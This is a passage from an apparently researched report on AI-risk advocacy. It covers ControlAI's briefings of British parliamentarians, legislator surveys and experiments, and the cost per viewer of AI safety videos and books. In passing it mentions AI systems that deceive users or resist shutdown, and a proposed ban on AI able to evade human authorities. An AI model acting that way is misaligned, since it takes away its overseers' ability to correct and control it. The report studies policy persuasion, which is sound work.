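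For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff ran a similar survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They invited 7,355 legislators and got 129 replies, about 2%. They found broad support in both parties for regulating AI. They argue that the parties have since begun to treat AI as part of older disputes, and that lobbyists have become better coordinated. This gives advocates a reason to approach lawmakers before they adopt a party position or hear from well-prepared lobbyists.

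*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. Few members had publicly taken artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. A member who says nothing may still know the argument about AI risk well and see no advantage in repeating it.

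Advocates' own stories suggest that many offices knew very little about AI. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members there were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI to deceive its users or resist being shut down. The piece also quotes an advocate from outside ControlAI who works on US policy. In February 2025, this advocate met a Representative who did not know that nobody can simply read off how a language model reaches its answers. Two months later, the head of a district office asked the advocate for material explaining what a data center is.

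Officials who already work on the subject are often worried. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security*, also from the institute, reports that the survey had 111 respondents, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, and that 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. This fits Alfour's view better than Ruthenis's, because knowing about AI did not make these people dismissive. But the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and people who fear AI may have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it.

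So Alfour was probably right about most lawmakers when he wrote. But by late September, lawmakers were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, so far fewer of them could still have been hearing about the danger for the first time in a briefing.

### Experiments on legislators

Getting a lawmaker's attention is the one step that researchers have tested on a large scale. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six randomly assigned emails inviting the legislator to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also differed in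 whether they emphasized technological competition or ethics.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% relative to the control emails, so if 10% of control offices engaged, 12.8% would have engaged after the facts and 13.4% after a story. Schiff and Schiff judged the two equally effective. Messages about ethics and messages about competition also did equally well, among both Democrats and Republicans.

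This suggests that the choice between argument and framing hardly affects whether a legislator will take a look. We can't tell from it which would change a legislator's mind, and a click may have come from an aide. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release and were not about extinction.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators in the experiment were significantly more likely to engage if their state had no AI laws yet. This hints at diminishing returns, since one would expect it if the subject loses its novelty as lawmakers deal with it. However, the experiment could not randomly assign AI laws to states, so some other difference between the states may be responsible. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, so some of the offices with the most to learn were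 the hardest to reach.

Adam Zelizer's experiment came closer to what ControlAI does, because he briefed legislators in person. He worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. For each of about 75 legislators, he randomly chose four bills to brief them on, which let him compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of legislators he had not. Zelizer (2018) presents the results in *Legislating while Learning* as evidence that information affects the positions legislators take.

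Zelizer had two advantages that ControlAI lacked. He came from a caucus within the legislature, and his briefings concerned bills already before legislators, who had to take some position on them. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI risk, so the best evidence on briefings about it comes from ControlAI's own records.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI started with no contacts in the British Parliament and wrote to members without an introduction. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff alone. Of the 140 briefings, 42% were with members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

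She asked each of them to support a short statement. The statement notes that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, praises specialized AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

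Staffers and MPs who saw a draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to a June 2026 comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author. Of the signatories, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 were in the other legislatures. About three employees did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings.

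The staffers were wrong, and their mistake supports Soares's advice to speak openly. But the statement is less blunt than a talk by Soares. It attributes the warning about extinction to other people, so a signatory can support it without having an opinion on how likely extinction is. It also asks for something the government had already promised.

About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the campaign later signed. That is three times the persuasion rate of the canvassers in New Haven, but these politicians had agreed to meet. Lgonza and the co-author calculate that the 125 signatories make up about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, and that nearly all the others remain unconvinced or have never had a briefing. If ControlAI could meet all the others and the rate held, it would win over hundreds more. The rate would probably fall, because people who ignore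 a stranger's email about extinction are likely to be less receptive than those who answer it.

The conversion rate also implies that many people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who didn't yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would yield only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come another way, such as by email or from people who signed before they met the team. Lgonza and the co-author attribute 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that British constituents sent through ControlAI's website, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The remaining 40 or so may have come from people who heard about the campaign from colleagues, though the published figures don't show that.

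About half of those who sat through a briefing did not sign, which is some evidence against Alfour's claim that people care readily once they know. Some may have accepted the argument but been unable to act on it. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he was supposed to do, saying he could go home very aware and still not know. After that, she began suggesting next steps earlier in conversations. Others may not have believed her, and only a survey of the people who declined could show how many.

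### Did each supporter become easier to win?

García Martínez claims that the campaign had increasing returns. The first few supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt risky and the team was still learning how to explain the problem. Support then grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, each new supporter took less effort to win, because existing supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to get and more constituents wrote in. By early 2026, she wrote, the message was spreading faster and faster. A threshold model would predict a similar pattern.

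She doesn't date these stages, but the totals that ControlAI and others published allow a rough check. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, a year after it began in earnest. Alfour gave a total of 112 on February 21, 2026. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put it at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. The table assumes that the campaign began on December 1, 2024, and passed 100 supporters in mid-December 2025.

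| Period | New supporters | Months | New supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-December 2025 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Mid-December 2025 to February 21, 2026 | 12 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| February 21 to May 5, 2026 | 13 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| May 5 to July 30, 2026 | At least 1 | 2.8 | Under 2, if the total was still below 130 |

On these figures, support grew more slowly in 2026 than in the campaign's first year. The first rate falls to about 6.5 a month if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez gave her first briefings, but it is still higher than the later rates. The July figure may repeat an old total, so the apparent stall that summer is less certain than the earlier slowdown.

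The speedup could still have happened within 2025. García Martínez had briefed about 70 lawmakers by May. If nearly half of them signed, as in the campaign as a whole, ControlAI would have had about 34 supporters by mid-May, having gained about 6 a month. It would then have needed more than 9 a month to pass 100 by mid-December. So growth probably sped up around the time she describes, and then slowed again. This estimate depends heavily on how many people signed without a meeting in the early months.

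Her claim is also about the effort behind each sign-up, which sign-ups per month don't measure. She had held just over 150 meetings by February, when there were 112 supporters, or about 1.3 meetings per supporter. By May, the campaign had held roughly 10 more meetings and gained 13 more supporters, or fewer than one meeting per new supporter. Both meeting totals are rounded, and the two sources may not count meetings in the same way. But if they are roughly right, support grew more slowly in 2026 because ControlAI held fewer meetings in Britain, not because lawmakers had become harder to persuade.

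A reader of Alfour's essay counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters in February. By May there were about 46 MPs, so they accounted for nearly all of the growth in supporters between those months. MPs signed at a rate of about 2.4 a month before February and about 4.6 a month afterward. Their signatures were probably more valuable than those of members of the Lords, because MPs have more power. The comparison relies on the reader's February count, which he was not sure of.

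A faster rate of signing could have causes other than lawmakers following one another. García Martínez points out that sexualized deepfakes had made AI a political problem and that progress in AI had become visible in daily life, both of which may have made lawmakers more willing to listen. She also compares briefing to tennis, which people learn by playing. A team that has given 100 briefings is likely to be more persuasive in the next 40, even if no lawmaker cares who else has signed.

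A slower rate could also be the result of ControlAI taking on more work. After winning its first 100 supporters, it began asking for a ban on superintelligence, helping to draft legislation and working abroad. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, reports that one employee in Canada and one in Germany increased the number of lawmakers briefed in the two countries from about 50 to over 100 within two months. With fewer than 15 people, the organization could not do all this and keep up the same pace in Britain.

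The least comfortable explanation for ControlAI is that the most receptive lawmakers signed first. García Martínez noticed that a lawmaker's party mattered less than whether they had a background in computer science or an interest in problems that require cooperation, such as climate change. There is a limited number of such lawmakers, and they are the most likely to answer a stranger's email about AI. The campaign would slow as it ran short of them, even if 90% of parliamentarians had never been briefed.

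ControlAI could settle much of this by publishing the date of each first email, meeting and signature. If the share of meetings that led to a signature rose while the team's message stayed the same, that would be evidence of a cascade. If the share of emails that led to a meeting fell, the team was probably running out of receptive lawmakers. Better still, ControlAI could copy Zelizer by randomly choosing which lawmakers to approach first in each new country, then comparing them with those not yet approached.

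### Comparison with other campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. To their credit, the writers disclose all this and invite criticism, but they chose the comparison campaigns and judged how demanding each campaign's request was.

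The table shows the three campaigns that most resemble ControlAI's in asking individual members of Parliament to support a specific demand. The last two columns are calculated from the comparison's figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per month | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | About 3 | 7.8 | 31 |
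| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law, from 2020 | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 3.7 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union, from 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 7.3 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law, from 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI's record looks good for a new organization with an unfamiliar message. But Zero Hour may have done as well per employee, and the People's Pledge won nearly twice as many MPs in less time. The other campaigns had help that ControlAI lacked, though. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and it had tens of thousands of registered supporters. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of the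 Big Ask.

The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years, although the MPs who supported it had only signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to little. So signatures that are easy to give can come before a major law. But the campaign also had a huge number of letters, a coalition of more than 100 organizations and a public that already accepted the problem. ControlAI collected its signatures before it had anything comparable.

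From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers at the department responsible for technology held almost nine meetings with the industry and its supporters for every one with anyone else. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

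These figures count only meetings with ministers. ControlAI mostly briefs ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings with companies aren't recorded. Ministers also have good reasons to talk to companies they may regulate. Still, in Britain the government controls most of what Parliament passes. ControlAI's next 100 signatures might be worth less than regular meetings with a single minister if they come from members with no say over what passes.

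### What the signatures led to

Several readers of Alfour's essay doubted that the signatures meant much. One looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four he found nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and data centers. He also noted that 33 MPs had signed another motion critical of AI that February, which suggested to him that about 35 signatures were not hard to get. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. In his view, information may be enough to get the first kind, but the second requires persuading people of a worldview.

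Alfour replied that he wanted to disprove the experts who told him that politicians could not hear about extinction, and that ControlAI wants a series of public actions, each harder than the last. This is a fair answer about the experts, but it leaves open whether the people who took the easy step will take a hard one.

The supporters' priorities vary. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign's push in Parliament, told Ahmed that companies are racing toward a technology they admit could threaten humanity. She also complained that Britain is falling behind in AI and said success would include serious investment in British AI. Someone can sincerely hold both views, but a government could make the investment and ignore the rest.

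A few supporters went further. The Lords debated superintelligence and extinction risk twice in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report that considers superintelligence among the possible causes of such emergencies. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. At most about three in ten of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement backed the amendment, and that assumes Sobel and all eleven co-sponsors had signed the statement.

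In 2026, Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of AI that can override or evade human authorities, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

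The bill is far more demanding than the statement, and ControlAI found a lawmaker willing to sponsor it within about two years of its first briefings. But it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The bill is good evidence that briefings can produce a committed ally, but weak evidence that they can produce a law. Sobel's role in both proposals also suggests that turning one signatory into an ally can achieve more than adding dozens of new signatories.

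### From awareness to commitment

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) examines the difference between signing a statement and doing what Sobel did. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, and he warns readers to discount his argument for that reason. He sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0, they know that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they do so even when they have to sacrifice something or end up isolated.

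Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and he counts roughly three members at Level 3. He concludes that more advocacy would now do more good than more research.

He adds that the number of members speaking up was a handful in early 2023 and has doubled about every five and a half months since. Those figures are inconsistent. Starting from four, the number would have passed 600 after about 40 months at that rate, which is more members than Congress has. Growth from four to 40 in that time means the number doubled about once a year. That is still fast, but an advocate who expected most of Congress to speak up by the end of 2027 would probably be disappointed.

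One of Segerie's readers objected that the levels are too far apart and proposed eight, with separate steps for people who are privately worried, people who have said so publicly and people who have acted on it at least once. Segerie agreed. The finer scale matters for measuring returns because a briefing that moves someone from ignorance to private worry would not show up in a list of signatures or public statements.

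Keyword searches can also easily overlook people who describe the danger in other words. Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI to show how seldom anyone raises existential risk, and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to review all of them and found that 108, or 7%, raised concerns about losing control or something similar. Segerie accepted the correction but replied that only about nine of them described a truly existential threat. Most of the submissions came from organizations hoping to influence officials, so they show what officials are likely to hear rather than what officials believe.

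Segerie and ControlAI disagree about how much one meeting can do. ControlAI gets a signature from about half the people it meets. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations barely shifted voters' attitudes, and he expects almost nothing from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. He thinks officials are convinced when they hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people, and that funders are wrong to refuse to pay for a second group to deliver it.

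Both can be right if a signature is a small step. A lawmaker may sign after one good meeting but need five more before sponsoring a bill. An advocate could then get fewer new signatures per meeting over time, while each further conversation still brought existing supporters closer to doing something difficult. ControlAI could test this by offering regular follow-up meetings to a random half of its signatories and counting how many in each half later speak in a debate or sponsor an amendment.

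Some officials have heard the argument and dismissed it, and neither Alfour's account nor Segerie's deals well with these cases. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, reported after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, and that many of them see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. More briefings by the same kind of messenger would not help with that. Segerie replies that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi, and that distrust of American companies is a reason to send advocates who are independent of them.

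Segerie's experience makes him doubt the view, held by others, that advocates should wait for an alarming event to persuade officials. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. When Segerie met with ministers' staff afterward, the news made it easier to talk about cyberattacks, but the staff went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. He had to tell them that Anthropic is good at marketing but that the underlying trend is real.

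The July break-in at Hugging Face was a clearer warning, but Berger told Ahmed that she had to scroll far down her news to find any report of it. She already knew why it mattered. A colleague who had never been briefed might have missed the story or taken it for an ordinary hack.

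## What mass outreach costs: estimates for videos, books and courses

ControlAI's staff persuade lawmakers one meeting at a time. Advocates who want to reach millions use videos, books and advertising instead, but until recently they published very little about the cost per person reached.

### A price for a minute of attention

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made what seems to be the first public attempt to compare such channels. They subtitled it *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, after the organization that ranks charities by how much good a donation does. In the newsletter version, Chen explains that Manifund, a funding platform, supports many of these videos and that he wanted to know what the money achieved. They score each channel as

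score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost in dollars

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Qa is audience quality, which is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent. Qf is message fidelity, or how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to send. The cost counts unpaid work at a fair wage and subtracts income from advertisements and sponsors.

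For Miles's videos, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched a third of each one, for a total of 31.6 million minutes. He estimated the cost at $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), so each dollar bought about 32 minutes. With an audience weight of 12 and the other two weights at 1, the score is about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Miles replied with his own figures, and the table shows his score recalculated from them.

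| Version | Minutes watched | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Actual watch time on his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| With his videos for Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,700 |
| The same, counting only his grants | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

His score in the last row is too high, because it ignores the income he gave up to make videos. Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, also has its own costs. But even in the second row, his score rises by almost half without changing any opinion about quality.

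Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips, mostly excerpts from other people's interviews, were near the bottom with a score of about 2, based on 18 minutes per dollar and a combined quality weight of 0.1. Trazzi objected that the estimate of minutes was too low by a factor of ten. His watch time and Abramovitch's cost figure give about 160 minutes per dollar. That makes the score 16 with Abramovitch's weight, or about 160 with the weight of 1.0 that Trazzi gave his clips. Trazzi had first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it when another commenter found that hard to believe.

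The channels' ranking depends just as much on such choices. Michael Dickens, another commenter on the estimate, ranked ten of them by views per dollar, ignoring length and quality. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first, with 217 views per dollar, and Miles came seventh, with 7. When Dickens combined views with minutes, the clips fell to fifth and Miles to eighth. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and had spent about $4.4 million, did poorly in every version of the ranking.

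Miles's weight of 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a workspace and a social event in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. That is a good reason to value his audience if the aim is to recruit researchers, but weak evidence that his viewers are worth twelve times as much for changing public opinion, since many may have been interested already.

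### What the minutes leave out

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a malaria charity hands out rather than the malaria it prevents. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory suggested counting changed minds instead, and estimated that the group's media work had converted about 1.8 million people, with an average conversion rate of 22%. Changed minds are the right kind of thing to measure, but the observatory counts conversions in a one-sided way that can inflate the rate, and the founder admits that his readership figures may be too high.

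Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, prefers to count actions. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails.

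Actions can also be a misleading measure. At the rate constituents' emails won signatures for ControlAI in Britain, the whole Siliconversations video would have been worth one or two signatures. Trazzi also concedes that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years, which would not show up in a count of clicks.

Abramovitch agrees that funders ultimately want action. He defends minutes as a proxy because hardly anyone acts after a clip of less than a minute, whereas people do act on long podcasts and books. Advertisers seem to agree, since Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, says they pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. Spartz has a stake in long videos because he makes them, but he doesn't control what advertisers pay.

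Dickens mainly objects that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thinks the decline is slight. Asked to choose, he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. That makes an hour-long viewer worth 17 to 20 two-minute viewers, compared with 30 in his own formula. If value grew with the logarithm of the minutes watched, as Dickens suggests, the figure would be about 6. The difference matters most for podcasts, where a few loyal listeners can account for most of the minutes.

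Viewers also overlap between channels. In Trazzi's experience, people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, and he went through a podcast, the original report and two videos about one scenario, *AI 2027*. The formula counts him as a new audience each time. He says he understood the scenario better after each one, but he was already convinced enough to make AI safety videos himself.

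The best record of costs comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs the video channel AI in Context. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, Chana Messinger (2025) reports that the channel's video about *AI 2027* cost about $160,000, including staff time. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025, the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of about 11 cents per hour watched.

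Messinger thinks an hour of watching could be worth from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The equivalent of a reading hour therefore cost between 33 cents and $33. Even the higher figure compares well with some of the organization's other programs, but she has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently. In January 2026 she called this the biggest open question for her team.

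The cost per view was about 1.8 cents. To match the earlier hypothetical campaign's $5 per person persuaded, the video would have to persuade about one person per 280 views. That seems achievable given the experiments with short articles, although participants in those experiments were paid for their attention, and the video's average viewer watched 29% of it.

### Advertising, films and books

Abramovitch and Chen compare their channels with buying attention directly. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, or 8 minutes of viewing per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in 2025 cost about $8 million and reached 120 million people, also about 8 minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

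Much of the large gap between this and a score of 150 to 300 comes from the quality weights. Miles's original 32 minutes per dollar is only four times what YouTube promotion buys. Advertising is also easier to scale, since a campaign can quickly buy another million views at a similar price but can't reliably produce another hit like the *AI 2027* video. People who see an advertisement did not choose to watch it, so they are probably less interested, but more of them may be hearing the case for the first time.

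Films are harder to price. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views by September 2025. If people watched a third of it on average, that is 4.6 million minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the prize covered its cost, but if it did, each dollar bought 228 minutes of viewing before any quality weights. A documentary by Trazzi on a California AI bill is now required viewing in a policy course at Berkeley, where the audience is tiny but may matter more than its size suggests.

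*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a success by publishing standards. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list of October 5, 2025, less than three weeks after publication, according to an encyclopedia entry on the book. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it one of the year's best books, according to its library listing. But we can't tell from the bestseller list how many copies sold, how many buyers finished the book or how many of them already agreed with it.

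The cost is just as unclear. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the book a "slam dunk" but said the institute does not publish full lists of its outputs and budget. It prefers donors who will fund a range of long shots without a detailed justification for each. When a critic asked how the institute could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee relied mostly on their own judgment.

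Abramovitch estimates that a book takes about 1,000 minutes to read. At that rate, 84,000 people would have to finish this one to match the watch time of the *AI 2027* video. But the book also gave Soares a reason to speak at Harvard, and 80,000 Hours chose it as the subject of its third big video. The book's cost per reader would leave out everyone who encountered the argument through the talk or the video.

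### The 2023 models of programs for researchers

In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety estimated the costs and benefits of outreach to researchers, measuring the benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems hard to fool. A professor counts as ten scientists, and work done a year later counts 20% less.

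| Program | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event did best mainly because it cost about $15 per participant. The center assumed that attendees, many of them professors with long careers ahead, would shift their research very slightly toward safety, but nobody had checked whether they did. The center warned that most of its assumptions were quick guesses, and that switching between two plausible views of which research matters could change the results more than a thousandfold. It recommended comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar people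 who had not taken part.

These models are mostly of historical interest, and they concern what researchers work on rather than what they believe. But unlike the YouTube estimate, they were meant to show how results change as a budget grows. The center estimated that a workshop with only $35,000 would still produce 250 research years. By that estimate, the remaining $75,000 added just 110 more, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The center chose the relationship between budget and research years partly by intuition, so the example illustrates diminishing returns but is not evidence of them.

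### What the next dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they measured average cost and that a funder should care about marginal cost. Their treatment of income shows how much the two can differ. They estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so they divided its minutes by the remaining $250,000, which tripled its score. If it had earned $740,000 with the same audience, its score would have been 25 times as high as that, even though a podcast that covers its own costs may not need a donation.

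The estimate also covers only channels that survived. A commenter pointed out that an estimate for YouTube as a whole would have to include channels that failed. A new grant applicant is more likely to resemble the creators of those channels than Miles.

80,000 Hours spent $14.90 in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024 for each hour people engaged with its services and content, according to a reader's calculation in a comment on *80,000 Hours review 2023 to mid 2025*. Between those years, annual spending rose by $3.7 million and annual engagement by 133,000 hours, so each added hour cost about $28. Some of the money went into hiring and career services that may produce results later, so these figures are only a rough measure of what outreach costs.

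80,000 Hours has since cut digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, following an internal analysis of their impact. Its *Half-year update* (2026) attributes its newsletter's slower growth mainly to lower marketing spending. So the marketing had brought in subscribers, but apparently at a price the organization no longer wanted to pay. Over the same period, it doubled its video staff.

Its second big video, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost 39 cents per hour watched, three and a half times as much as the first. This could reflect diminishing returns, and Messinger lists lost novelty among the possible reasons, but two videos are too few to establish a trend. She also thinks the first video was exceptional, partly because other people's videos about *AI 2027* did unusually well too. By March 2026 the second had passed three million views,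 which most channels would consider a success.

Creators already have some of the data that would help, since YouTube shows them how many views come from existing subscribers. Where it doesn't, Dickens suggests counting views above the channel's usual number as new people. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the other 90,000 count as new. A channel could also vary its advertising budget from month to month and record how many new viewers each increase brings. If the first $10,000 brings in 50,000 new people and the next $10,000 only 20,000, the cost of an added viewer has risen from 20 cents to 50 cents.

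Randomizing by town, which this report suggested earlier for campaigns in general, would be an expensive way to find out whether those viewers change their minds. If 30% of a town's adults watched and 5% of those viewers changed their minds, opinion would move by 1.5 percentage points, and a poll would need around 17,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. It would be cheaper to recruit a few thousand people, send the video to a random half and survey everyone a month later. Including people who had already seen several such videos would show what another one adds.

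Funders have expanded without waiting for such evidence. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* pitched a training program as "attention arbitrage", arguing that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure is an average for existing channels, but the fellowship was for emerging creators.

Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship with Akshyae Singh. It trained 11 creators in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that the creators made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks. These received an estimated 7 million views, fewer than the *AI 2027* video alone. Singh also reports that many of the creators at least doubled their audience, so the views may keep coming, but doesn't give the cost of this first group. The program has since chosen a second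 group of 14 (*Meet the fellows Frame Fellowship cohort 2.0*).

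## From public concern to votes and laws

Persuading people about AI risk reduces the risk only if it changes what companies or governments do. Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, yet by early December 2026 Congress had not required any.

This gap would not surprise political scientists. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later changes in policy. Policy usually moved in the same direction as opinion, especially when opinion had changed a lot and the issue was salient. But policy can move toward public opinion and still fall far short of what most people want. When Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states, the law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on more salient issues.

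Salience matters because it affects whether a legislator could lose votes over an issue. If Dana, the nurse, wants AI companies audited but chooses candidates based on hospital bills, her representative can oppose audits and keep both her vote and the companies' donations. Once she is ready to vote based on AI, he has to choose between her vote and the donations.

### The states acted first

California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York in December, and Illinois on July 6, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that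 the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies can't easily avoid the rules.

These laws address catastrophic risk by name, but they mainly require transparency and don't limit how fast companies build more capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

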